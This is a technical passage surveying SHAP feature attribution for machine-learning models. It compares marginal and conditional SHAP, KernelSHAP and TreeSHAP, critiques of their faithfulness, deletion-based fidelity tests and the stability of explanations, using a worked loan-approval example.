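Conditional SHAP gives the unused feature half the credit, because its value is enough to predict the output. An unused feature also gets credit if it is only an imperfect copy of the used one. If the two features were standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and both had a value of 1, the unused one would get 0.4 out of a total of 1.

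#### The case for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right and that the approximation in the original software was better than the theory behind it. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the income entered into the model. Changing the entered income doesn't change the other entries, even if real income and real savings are correlated. Only the entries cause the output, so an explanation of the model should fix some entries without changing the distribution of the rest, as the marginal version does.

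They also tested both versions on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the mean. Marginal SHAP was closer to this target, but that product is exactly the formula for marginal SHAP on a linear model, so the result adds little to the argument.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it breaks the axioms when one reads them as statements about the model. A feature that the model doesn't use can get a nonzero score, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a lender uses a forbidden feature. The scores for a sum of two models also may not equal the sum of the two models' scores.

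Sundararajan and Najmi also show that conditional SHAP can give misleading scores on real data. If nobody else has exactly A's income, the only matching record is A's own, so the conditional average equals A's output. When every value in a record is unique, whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference, and all the features end up with equal scores. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches reduces the problem, but the user then has to decide how close a match must be, much as a LIME user has to choose a kernel width.

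#### The case against it

Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both versions. Marginal SHAP runs the model on off-distribution inputs. In their example, a model's third feature is always the product of the first two. If the first two are known and the third comes from someone else's record, the combination is almost certainly impossible.

Suppose we add a second model to Janzing's two-feature example, one that outputs 11 times the first feature minus 10 times the second. The two features are always equal, so both models give the same output for every record that can occur. For the record where both features are 1, marginal SHAP gives the features 0.5 and 0 under the original model, but 5.5 and −5 under the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 under both models.

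The main question is whether two models that agree on all real inputs should get the same explanation. They shouldn't if the explanation is meant to describe the formula, because their formulas differ. But if it is meant to describe how the model treats real applicants, it is hard to see why the model's output on inputs no applicant will ever have should affect the scores.

Another weakness of conditional SHAP is that its scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes other features' scores, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In the loan example, suppose A's file lists the savings score twice. Each savings column then gets 0.33, for a total of 0.67 instead of 0.5, and employment status drops from −0.375 to −0.54. Income stays at 0.375 but now ranks above either savings column. Marginal SHAP would give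 zero to a copy the model doesn't use and leave the other scores unchanged.

#### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set them to their averages one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable because, in logistic regression, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. Still, the test shows that conditional SHAP can direct a refused applicant towards features that the model doesn't use.

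Chen and colleagues' other experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, added noise, and trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. The aim here was to learn about the genes, and sharing credit among correlated ones helped. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So the experiment supports sharing credit among correlated genes, but not necessarily through conditional SHAP.

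Chen and colleagues also see a use for the property that Sundararajan and Najmi object to. They predicted death within five years for 25,535 people, using a linear model that left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features that the model did use, such as waist circumference. In the same way, it could reveal that a lender's model is relying on a proxy for a characteristic that the lender had deliberately excluded. (They acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could find such proxies too.)

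The marginal version is better for explaining what the model does with an applicant's file, provided that the off-distribution inputs don't dominate the result. The conditional version is better for learning about the people who receive a given score. In the loan model the two versions agree because the features are independent, and both give A's savings 0.5.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another option, in which setting one feature also shifts the features it causes. If salary determines tax, salary gets some credit in a model that uses only tax, but tax gets none in a model that uses only salary. For linear models, marginal SHAP omits such indirect effects. When two features are correlated only because they share a cause, the causal scores equal the marginal ones. The user needs to know the causal structure, which often can't be determined from the data alone.

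### KernelSHAP

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, call KernelSHAP the most popular way to approximate SHAP values. It works with any model and is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression returns the Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and gives each subset $S$ the weight

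$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The software picks subsets of features and estimates $v(S)$ for each one by pasting the applicant's known values into the background records and averaging the model's outputs. It then fits a weighted sum to these estimates, and the coefficients are the SHAP values. For a model with ten features, a subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME instead gives the least weight to copies that share almost nothing with the original. SHAP's weighting formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the scores to add up exactly. The user doesn't have to choose a kernel width, but still has to choose the background data.

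The main difficulty is the amount of computation. Three features have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion, and each subset requires one run of the model for every background record. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background records and up to 1,024 subsets to explain 9,000 predictions from a credit dataset with ten features. This required up to about 920 million model runs and took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

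KernelSHAP therefore usually makes two approximations. It uses a small sample of background records instead of the whole population, and when there are many features, it also samples the subsets. Both can change the scores from one run to the next, as the section on stability describes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues know of no result that bounds how far KernelSHAP's output can be from the true values. Replacing the conditional average with the marginal one is a further approximation only if the goal was conditional SHAP, and it introduces no error if Janzing and colleagues are right.

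### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP works only with decision trees and models built from them. It uses the structure of the trees to calculate the scores without sampling subsets of features. For other models, the exact calculation is impractical because the work doubles with each extra feature, but TreeSHAP avoids this doubling.

TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version uses a background dataset to calculate marginal SHAP values. Its only approximation is using a sample of records to represent the population. The original version needs no background dataset. It follows the applicant's branch when a tree splits on a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way.

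Kumar and colleagues classify the original version as conditional because it uses information about the distribution of the training records, but it only roughly approximates conditional SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg told them it assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". This distribution contains no information about features that the tree doesn't use, so those features always get zero. In the example with two identical features, if the tree splits only on the first, the second gets a score of 0, whereas exact conditional SHAP gives it 0.25.

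## Whether the scores are faithful to the model

Exact SHAP gives A's savings a score of 0.5, the highest of the three features, although changing A's savings alone cannot change A's output. Critics treat results like this as proof that SHAP is unfaithful. Defenders reply that the score is a correct answer to a question about the average applicant. They disagree partly because "faithful" has at least four meanings.

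### Four meanings of "faithful"

The easiest test of faithfulness to check is whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. Exact SHAP always passes this test because of the efficiency axiom, but many useless explanations would pass too. For A, scores of 100 for income and −99.5 for savings would also add up to 0.5.

Another meaning is agreement with local sensitivity, which is how much the output moves when a feature changes slightly. For A this is 1 for income and 0 for savings. (Employment status has only two values, so it can't change slightly.)

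An explanation might also count as faithful if it names the features the model uses for this applicant. For A, those are employment status and income. This test depends only on which scores are zero.

Finally, the scores might predict what happens when someone changes or removes a feature. Setting A's income score to the average lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, reclassifying A as self-employed raises it to 2, and setting A's savings to the average leaves it unchanged. "Removing" a feature always means replacing its value, and the result depends on the replacement.

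SHAP's score for A's savings fails every test except adding up. But a failed test doesn't always mean that SHAP's score is wrong. Suppose another lender approves anyone with either a good income or good savings, and an applicant has both. The applicant would still be approved without one of them, so a test that removes one feature at a time gives both features a score of zero. If half of applicants have a good income and, independently, half have good savings, the average output is 0.75 and SHAP gives each feature 0.125, which explains the approval better than two zeros.

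### Behaviour near the applicant

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, argue that a SHAP score may contain no information about how the output responds to small changes in a feature. Their argument has three premises:

1. The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up as described above, and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties.
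2. The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with many different behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.
3. The background data include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. A single training record is enough.

To illustrate the argument, suppose a model's only feature is the income score. Half the background applicants score −1 and half score 1, and we want to explain the output for an applicant who scores 0.5. With one feature, the SHAP value is this applicant's output minus the average output. All four models below output 0.5 for this applicant.

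| Output for incomes from 0.3 to 0.7 | Output at −1 | Output at 1 | Average output | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with income | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Falls with income | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Constant | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rises with income | −1 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |

Among the first three models, a small raise increases one prediction, lowers another and leaves the third unchanged, yet income gets the same score in all three. The first and last models respond identically to a small raise, but income's score changes sign because the two models differ for high earners. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

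They then imagine a user who has to choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", using only the scores. Sensitivity is the user's chance of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping the first when it is true. Both are for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. The main theorem is

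$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

People do use Shapley values in a way that the theorem shows is unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone couldn't establish this, though the researchers may still have been right about the rules.

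The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out that SHAP works well on the networks that training on real data produces. Those may never include the awkward models that the proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two ways. They first consider a random family of simple curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the background values average zero and their $n$th powers average between 1/2 and 1, the score at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope there at least a quarter of the time.

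They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether the attributions could identify which direction raised the output and which features the output was unusually sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of the experiments. On the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better but failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to guessing.

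Bilodeau and colleagues class LIME as a local method, which the theorem doesn't cover. Their version drew its copies from a small cloud around each example, without bins. The library's default for tables isn't local in this way, so the LIME result needs a qualification.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To check whether a feature matters near an applicant, for example, one can try $n$ random values of it and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

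$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, which is still fewer than the about 100,000 runs per prediction that Hwang and colleagues needed for SHAP on ten features. However, the guarantee requires a limit on how steep the model is, and decision trees have no such limit because their outputs jump.

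This argument rules out reading the direction or strength of a feature's local effect from its SHAP score. It doesn't affect the claim that SHAP correctly divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. The proof relies on that claim, because distant applicants change the score through the average.

### Credit from a rule that doesn't apply

Amoukou and Brunel start from the requirement that any local attribution method should give no credit to a feature that doesn't affect the output and isn't statistically dependent on a feature that does. They assume independent features and exact computation, so that neither correlation nor sampling error can cause a failure.

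Their example is the model described earlier, which switches between two weighted sums. For a case where the first sum applies, a feature $i$ that appears only in the second has the SHAP value

$$\phi_i = K\,a_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's coefficient in the sum that doesn't apply, and $K$ is proportional to the probability that that sum would apply to someone else. In the loan model, $K$ is half that probability, because savings comes before employment status in half the orders. For A this gives ¼ × 1 × 2 = 0.5, as before.

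Their Theorem 2.1 extends the result to any model that divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses a different weighted sum in each. A feature's SHAP value is a total over all the boxes, including those that don't contain the applicant. The feature's coefficient in another box affects this total if someone who shares some of the applicant's values could fall in that box. A separate part of the formula covers features that set the boundaries between boxes, as employment status does in the loan model.

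Amoukou and Brunel call the credited features irrelevant both locally and globally, but by "globally irrelevant" they mean only that a feature sets no boundary. Savings is globally irrelevant in this sense, even though it determines the output for half of all applicants. A feature that sets no boundary and has a coefficient of zero in every box still gets a SHAP value of zero, so the theorem is consistent with the null-player axiom.

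A defender of SHAP can reject the requirement, because SHAP compares A with an average that the rule for self-employed applicants helped to produce. The requirement is also hard to apply to many real models. A decision tree's output is constant within each box, so every coefficient is zero and no feature would count as active for anyone. A neural network usually has many small regions, with a nonzero coefficient for nearly every feature, so the requirement would rarely exclude a feature.

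The argument is strongest when a model applies a few distinct rules to large groups of people, as the loan model does. In that case, it is clear which features the model uses for a given applicant, and both exact SHAP and LIME get them wrong. Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, which explains regions instead of single predictions. The section on methods that explain groups directly covers it.

### Keeping the comparison local

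Both arguments so far blame SHAP's use of distant records. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. Their version varies the unknown features around the applicant's own values and measures how much the output spreads out:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x_S, \tilde X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The values $\tilde X_{\bar S}$ come from a normal distribution centred on the applicant. Each feature's variance is $\alpha$ times its variance in the training data, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes the explanation more local. A feature gets a large score if fixing it removes much of the spread in the model's output. Using variance to measure that spread follows from a few requirements, including that adding a constant to every output shouldn't change the scores and that deviations up and down should count equally.

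For Applicant A, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, the scores are about −0.101 for income, −0.059 for employment status and −0.001 for savings. They are negative because fixing a feature reduces the variance. This ranking matches what the model does for A much better than SHAP's ranking does. The score for savings is tiny because the method adds noise to employment status, which creates applicants who are, say, 90% salaried. If the method flipped the status in some copies instead, savings would get credit in proportion to how often that happened.

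The improvement has drawbacks. The scores add up to minus the local variance, −0.161 for A, so they no longer explain why A's output is 0.5. They also don't show the direction of a feature's effect. In a linear model, a feature's score depends on the square of its coefficient, so a feature that lowers the output gets the same score as one that raises it equally fast. A refused applicant could learn that income matters but not whether to raise or lower it. The user also has to choose $\alpha$.

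Gajewski and colleagues report that VARSHAP outperforms KernelSHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data. One of their tests uses three groups of simulated patients and changes the rule for the third group only. This is a good way to detect the problem, because an explanation for a patient in the first group shouldn't depend on how the model treats patients in the third.

### Features that no rule needs

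Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a different objection, based on logic. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. Each minimal set gives a rule, such as "if salaried and low income, then refuse". A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one of these rules, and irrelevant otherwise.

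They then argue that a good importance score should be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones, and should never rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Exact Shapley values can violate each condition.

The example in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* has the same structure as the loan model, but with yes-or-no features. Suppose a lender approves salaried applicants with a good income and self-employed applicants with good savings, and all eight combinations of features are equally common. A salaried applicant with a low income and good savings is refused. The only minimal rule that explains the refusal is "salaried and low income", so savings is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is still 1/8.

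If the same applicant has a good income, the lender approves. The two minimal rules are then "salaried and good income" and "good income and good savings". The second guarantees approval whatever the applicant's employment status. Employment status is relevant because it appears in the first rule, but its Shapley value is 0.

The refused applicant is the stronger of the two cases. Good savings make no difference to that applicant by any local test, so the score of 1/8 is hard to defend as a description of the rule. But the approved applicant would still be approved if reclassified as self-employed, so a score of zero for employment status correctly describes what would happen if only that feature changed. That score is wrong only if relevance is the standard.

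*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a more extreme case. A decision tree with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Fixing the last three at 0 guarantees this output, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet it gets the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while each of the other three gets −0.120. Learning that the first feature is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, and SHAP counts this increase toward the feature's value even though the actual output is 0.

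Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the first feature plays no part in producing the 0 or in changing it. In their view, the scores' opposite signs don't make the result reasonable, even though they show the first feature pushing the output towards 1 and the others pushing it back. They also find that opposite signs aren't a reliable warning. In 12% of all possible models with four yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign in at least one case.

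They examined all 65,534 such models, leaving out the two with constant outputs. In 99.7% of them, an irrelevant feature got a nonzero score in at least one of the 16 possible cases, and in 62% an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. But their totals imply that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most a tenth of the roughly one million individual cases, and it had the largest score in about 0.2%.

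Most of those models are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* also reports results for decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets, where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. The highest figure was for the mux6 dataset, in which two features select which of the other four becomes the output, the same kind of switch as in the loan model.

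*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that models with these problems exist for any number of features above two or three. The problems are therefore not limited to tiny models, but the proof doesn't show how common they are in larger ones.

Relevance has its own weaknesses as a standard. It treats a feature that matters in one rare combination the same as one that decides most cases. It also requires a rule to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones, so an off-distribution input can make a feature relevant. Ranking features by relevance can also take a lot of computation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes counting how often each feature appears in the minimal rules, with more weight for shorter rules, but the number of rules can grow exponentially.

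Huang and Marques-Silva describe the target of their proof as Shapley values for "rule-based explainability", but they also call the results decisive against Shapley values as a foundation for feature attribution in general. They have established only the narrower claim. The broader one would hold only if everyone wanted what their rules provide, and someone who asks about a prediction's gap from the average wants something else. Still, Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier paper that promoted Shapley values on the grounds that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. SHAP gives A's savings a nonzero contribution even though they have no influence on A's prediction.

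On the six benchmark datasets, the SHAP package reproduced the exact order of the features, which can be computed for these trees, in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases. That figure probably overstates the practical problem, because small models with yes-or-no features often produce exact ties, which a slight numerical error can turn into a wrong order. But in nearly 30% of cases the package got more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order, which is a lot with at most ten features.

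### What deletion tests can show

Most real models are too complicated for anyone to list their rules, so researchers often test explanations by deletion. They replace the features ranked highest in an explanation, run the model again and record how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is faithful to the model, the prediction should change more than it would if they replaced other features.

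Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran such a test on models that predict levels of malnutrition in Madagascar. The data had 253 records and 83 features. They trained a random forest, a neural network and a model built with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library, and explained 30 test cases with SHAP and LIME. They then replaced the top 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features with their averages and computed

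$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\text{masked}})|}{|f(x)|}$$

The table gives the mean fidelity at three of the five levels.

| Model | Explanation | 3 features replaced | 10 replaced | 82 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.757 |
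| Neural network | SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.734 |

For XGBoost, fidelity was about 0.62 whether three features were replaced or nearly all of them. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence. Its outputs were almost always close to 0 or 1, and they argue that replacing features shifted such outputs by a similar fraction no matter which features were replaced. They conclude that fidelity could no longer be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Fidelity varied almost as little for a more heavily constrained XGBoost model, staying at about 0.71.

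However, they read a fidelity near 1 as a sign that replacing the features shifts the prediction noticeably, but their formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't move at all. XGBoost's fidelity was 0.62 with only three features replaced, which by the formula means its predictions changed by 38% on average. This could mean that SHAP and LIME both found the few features that mattered, or that replacing almost any three features would have had the same effect. In some cases SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, so its "top three" were arbitrary, which counts against the first explanation.

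The formula also reverses the comparison for the neural network, where LIME gains from choosing features that make little difference to the output. Ralinirina and colleagues take LIME's drop from 0.984 to 0.734 as evidence that its top three features were important, but replacing them changed the output by only 1.6% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's top three. Their overall Trust Score, which averages fidelity with a measure of stability, is still higher for LIME on this network (0.812 against 0.729), mostly because of fidelity.

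Fidelity can give a wrong explanation a perfect score, as it does for applicant A. Replacing A's savings, SHAP's top feature, with the average leaves the output at 0.5, so the fidelity is 1. Replacing A's income, which the model does use, lowers the output to 0, so the fidelity is 0.

Correcting the formula would not settle which replacement values to use. The average employment status in the loan model is 0.5, so replacing A's status with the average produces a record that no real applicant could have, with an output of 1.25. Replacing features with averages can also favour one method by construction, as it favoured marginal SHAP in Chen and colleagues' test on LendingClub loans.

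The last column of the table is of little use for judging either explanation. With 82 of 83 features replaced, the SHAP and LIME tests use almost the same average record, so their scores nearly coincide for every model. Any useful comparison has to come from the first few features. It also needs a control, such as replacing three features chosen at random. If random replacement had also moved XGBoost's predictions by 38%, the scores would be no evidence that the explanations had found the features that matter to the model. A shift of only 2% would suggest that both had.

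A deletion test can prove that the model's output depends on the replaced features, at least when they take the replacement values. It can't prove that the remaining features don't matter, because one feature may substitute for another, as with the lender who accepts either a good income or good savings. It also doesn't check the sign or relative size of the scores unless it measures those separately. The average change over 30 cases could come from a moderate change in every prediction, or from about 11 predictions changing completely while the rest stayed the same.

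Good results on such tests don't rule out deception either. Ralinirina and colleagues note that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP to hide what a model relies on. An auditor who suspects that a lender uses a particular feature can get stronger evidence by changing that feature to other plausible values in real applicants' files and rerunning the lender's model.

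## How stable the scores are

A bank that explains Applicant A's prediction twice may get two different bar charts. If only the random seed changed, the difference is a fault, because the model and the applicant are the same. If the bank retrained its model between the two explanations, the charts may differ because the new model works differently.

### Running the explainer again

The simplest way to test stability is to repeat the random sampling with the same model, applicant and settings. Any difference in scores between runs is sampling error, assuming the user wants to compare the applicant with the whole population and not just with the records the software drew.

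Hwang and colleagues ran this test for SHAP on four public datasets, two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes. The datasets ranged from 392 to 45,960 records. They trained five types of model and explained each prediction five times, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per prediction. For each explanation, they drew 100 new background records, a number the official SHAP tutorials often use.

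By one measure, the Euclidean distance between two lists of scores, the runs looked nearly identical. Almost none of the distances exceeded the typical distance between two explanations that divide the credit partly at random. But this test is easy to pass because the benchmark assumes the same total credit, 0.4, for every prediction. When a prediction is close to the average, there is little credit to divide, so the distance stays small even if the ranking changes completely.

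The rankings were much less stable on Give Me Some Credit, one of the credit datasets. The table shows how often the top-ranked feature changed for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Predictions explained | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Predictions whose leading feature changed within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
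| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so KernelSHAP could use all 1,024 subsets of them instead of sampling them. The choice of background records therefore probably explains nearly all of the variation on that dataset.

When features have similar scores, small differences in those scores between runs can change the ranking a lot. In the loan model, A's exact SHAP values are 0.5 for savings and 0.375 for income, a gap of 0.125. With 100 random background records, the standard error of that gap is about 0.107, so income would rank above savings in about one run in eight, and two runs would order them differently about a fifth of the time. With 1,600 records, income would almost never rank above savings. But employment status has a score of −0.375, the same size as income's, so each of those two would rank above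 the other in about half of runs, however many records the software draws.

Hwang and colleagues give a real example from German Credit, an applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. Over five runs, the score for the amount of credit ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank varied from first to sixth. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that near-ties may explain the changes in ranking, but they didn't directly measure the gaps between neighbouring features.

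A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they were less stable for confident predictions with several types of model.

Using more background records makes the scores more stable. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600, but using 1,600 records requires about sixteen times as many model runs. The CTE method, which selects 100 records that represent the training data well, reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

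A faster option is to group the training records into 100 clusters with the K-means algorithm and use the cluster centres as the background. Reruns then agree closely, because the algorithm finds similar centres each time. But the centres represent artificial, typical people, so SHAP no longer compares the applicant with the real population. As an extreme case, suppose the loan model's whole background were reduced to one salaried applicant with average income and savings. SHAP would give A's income 0.5 and the other features zero on every run. This correctly explains why A scored higher than that applicant, but not why A scored higher than the average of all applicants.

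For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features with K-means differed from those with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, but in only 6% with 100 random records.

Hwang and colleagues also tested a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, so many that KernelSHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs, and the top feature differed in 34% to 38%.

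LIME's results also vary between runs. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) tested LIME and KernelSHAP on models that predict the outcome of a business process from its sequence of events. They explained ten cases from each of 22 datasets, using ten random seeds. In each run, they added events in order of importance until the selection was enough to determine the prediction. They then scored how similar the selections were across runs, with 1 meaning they were identical.

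For a neural network, LIME's stability scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 across datasets. SHAP's ranged from 0.23 to 1 on ten datasets, and it ran out of memory on the other twelve. LIME tended to be less stable for longer sequences, and SHAP's three lowest scores were on datasets with more than 300 types of event. Yaacov and colleagues were promoting a rival method and tested only ten cases per dataset. Still, the wide ranges suggest that stability on one dataset is a poor predictor of stability on another.

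### Changing the input slightly

Real records contain rounding errors and out-of-date figures, so users might hope that a small change to A's file would change the explanation only slightly. One can test this by adding a little noise to the input while keeping the model and the explainer fixed. If the explainer is exact, sampling error can't contribute to the result.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, did this with TreeSHAP and four types of tree model. Their three datasets covered customers cancelling a phone contract, credit risk and employees leaving a company. For each model, they chose 100 test cases and made 20 copies of each, adding random noise of about 3% to the numerical features. They then computed

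$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_R}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_w}\right)$$

Here $\bar{D}_R$ is the average change in the SHAP values across the copies, and $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_w$ is the size of the original values. Both weight features by rank, so the second-ranked feature counts half as much as the first, and the third counts a third as much. A result of 1 means the values didn't change, and 0 means they changed by at least their original size.

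| Model | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.772 | 0.973 |
| CatBoost | 0.867 | 0.969 |
| XGBoost | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| LightGBM | 0.700 | 0.936 |

LightGBM's average stability score was highest on the original employee dataset and lowest on the same dataset after Văduva and colleagues balanced the two outcomes by adding synthetic examples of employees who left. The added examples raised the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies leavers, from 0.375 to 0.448, but made its explanations much less stable. After balancing, the explanation for at least one employee had a stability score of 0.

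A low score doesn't prove the explanation was wrong. A decision tree's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold, and a faithful explanation should change with it. CIES doesn't distinguish this from a fault in the explainer, because it doesn't require the prediction to stay the same. The results at other noise levels are consistent with such jumps. On the phone data, raising the noise from 1% to 10% lowered LightGBM's score from 0.882 to 0.761, so ten times as much noise only roughly doubled the loss of stability. If the SHAP values had changed smoothly, the loss should have grown much more.

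(The noise may also differ from ordinary reporting errors. Văduva and colleagues rescale the features first. If this sets each average to zero, as rescaling usually does, values near the average receive almost no noise.)

A high score doesn't show that an explanation is right either. With 3% noise on A's income and savings, A's exact SHAP explanation has a CIES of about 0.97. It reliably ranks savings first, although the model doesn't use A's savings.

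### Encoding a feature differently

Data engineers often replace exact values with bands, such as age groups. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how this affects explanations when the model stays the same. He trained a random forest to predict which people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000. He then replaced each age with the midpoint of its band before passing the records to the model. He used three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

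Patel explained predictions for 120 people with KernelSHAP and LIME, with LIME's own binning turned off. He also reran each explainer on the original data with different seeds to measure how much the score for age changed when only the seed did. The table shows the median change from banding as a multiple of the change from rerunning.

| Age bands | SHAP | LIME | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
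| 3, equal widths | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal widths | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal widths | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

Banding always mattered more than rerunning for SHAP, but for LIME it clearly did so only with the three wide bands. However, Patel's SHAP reruns seem to have kept the same 40 background records and changed only the subsets of features. If so, they left out the main source of variation on Give Me Some Credit, and redrawing the background too would have made the SHAP multiples smaller.

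Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, banding age inside the model is equivalent to explaining the original model with banded ages in both the person's record and the background data, so the changes in SHAP's scores were not errors. With three equal-width bands, the model treats everyone under about 41 as if they were 29. A 40-year-old's explanation then correctly describes how the model treats a 29-year-old, but it would be wrong to read it as a statement about being 40. The equivalence does not hold for LIME, because LIME still draws its altered copies from the original ages.

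Part of the difference between the methods may come from their definitions. SHAP's scores have to add up to the model's output, so a change in the output must change the scores. LIME's fitted sum includes a constant term, which can absorb the change instead.

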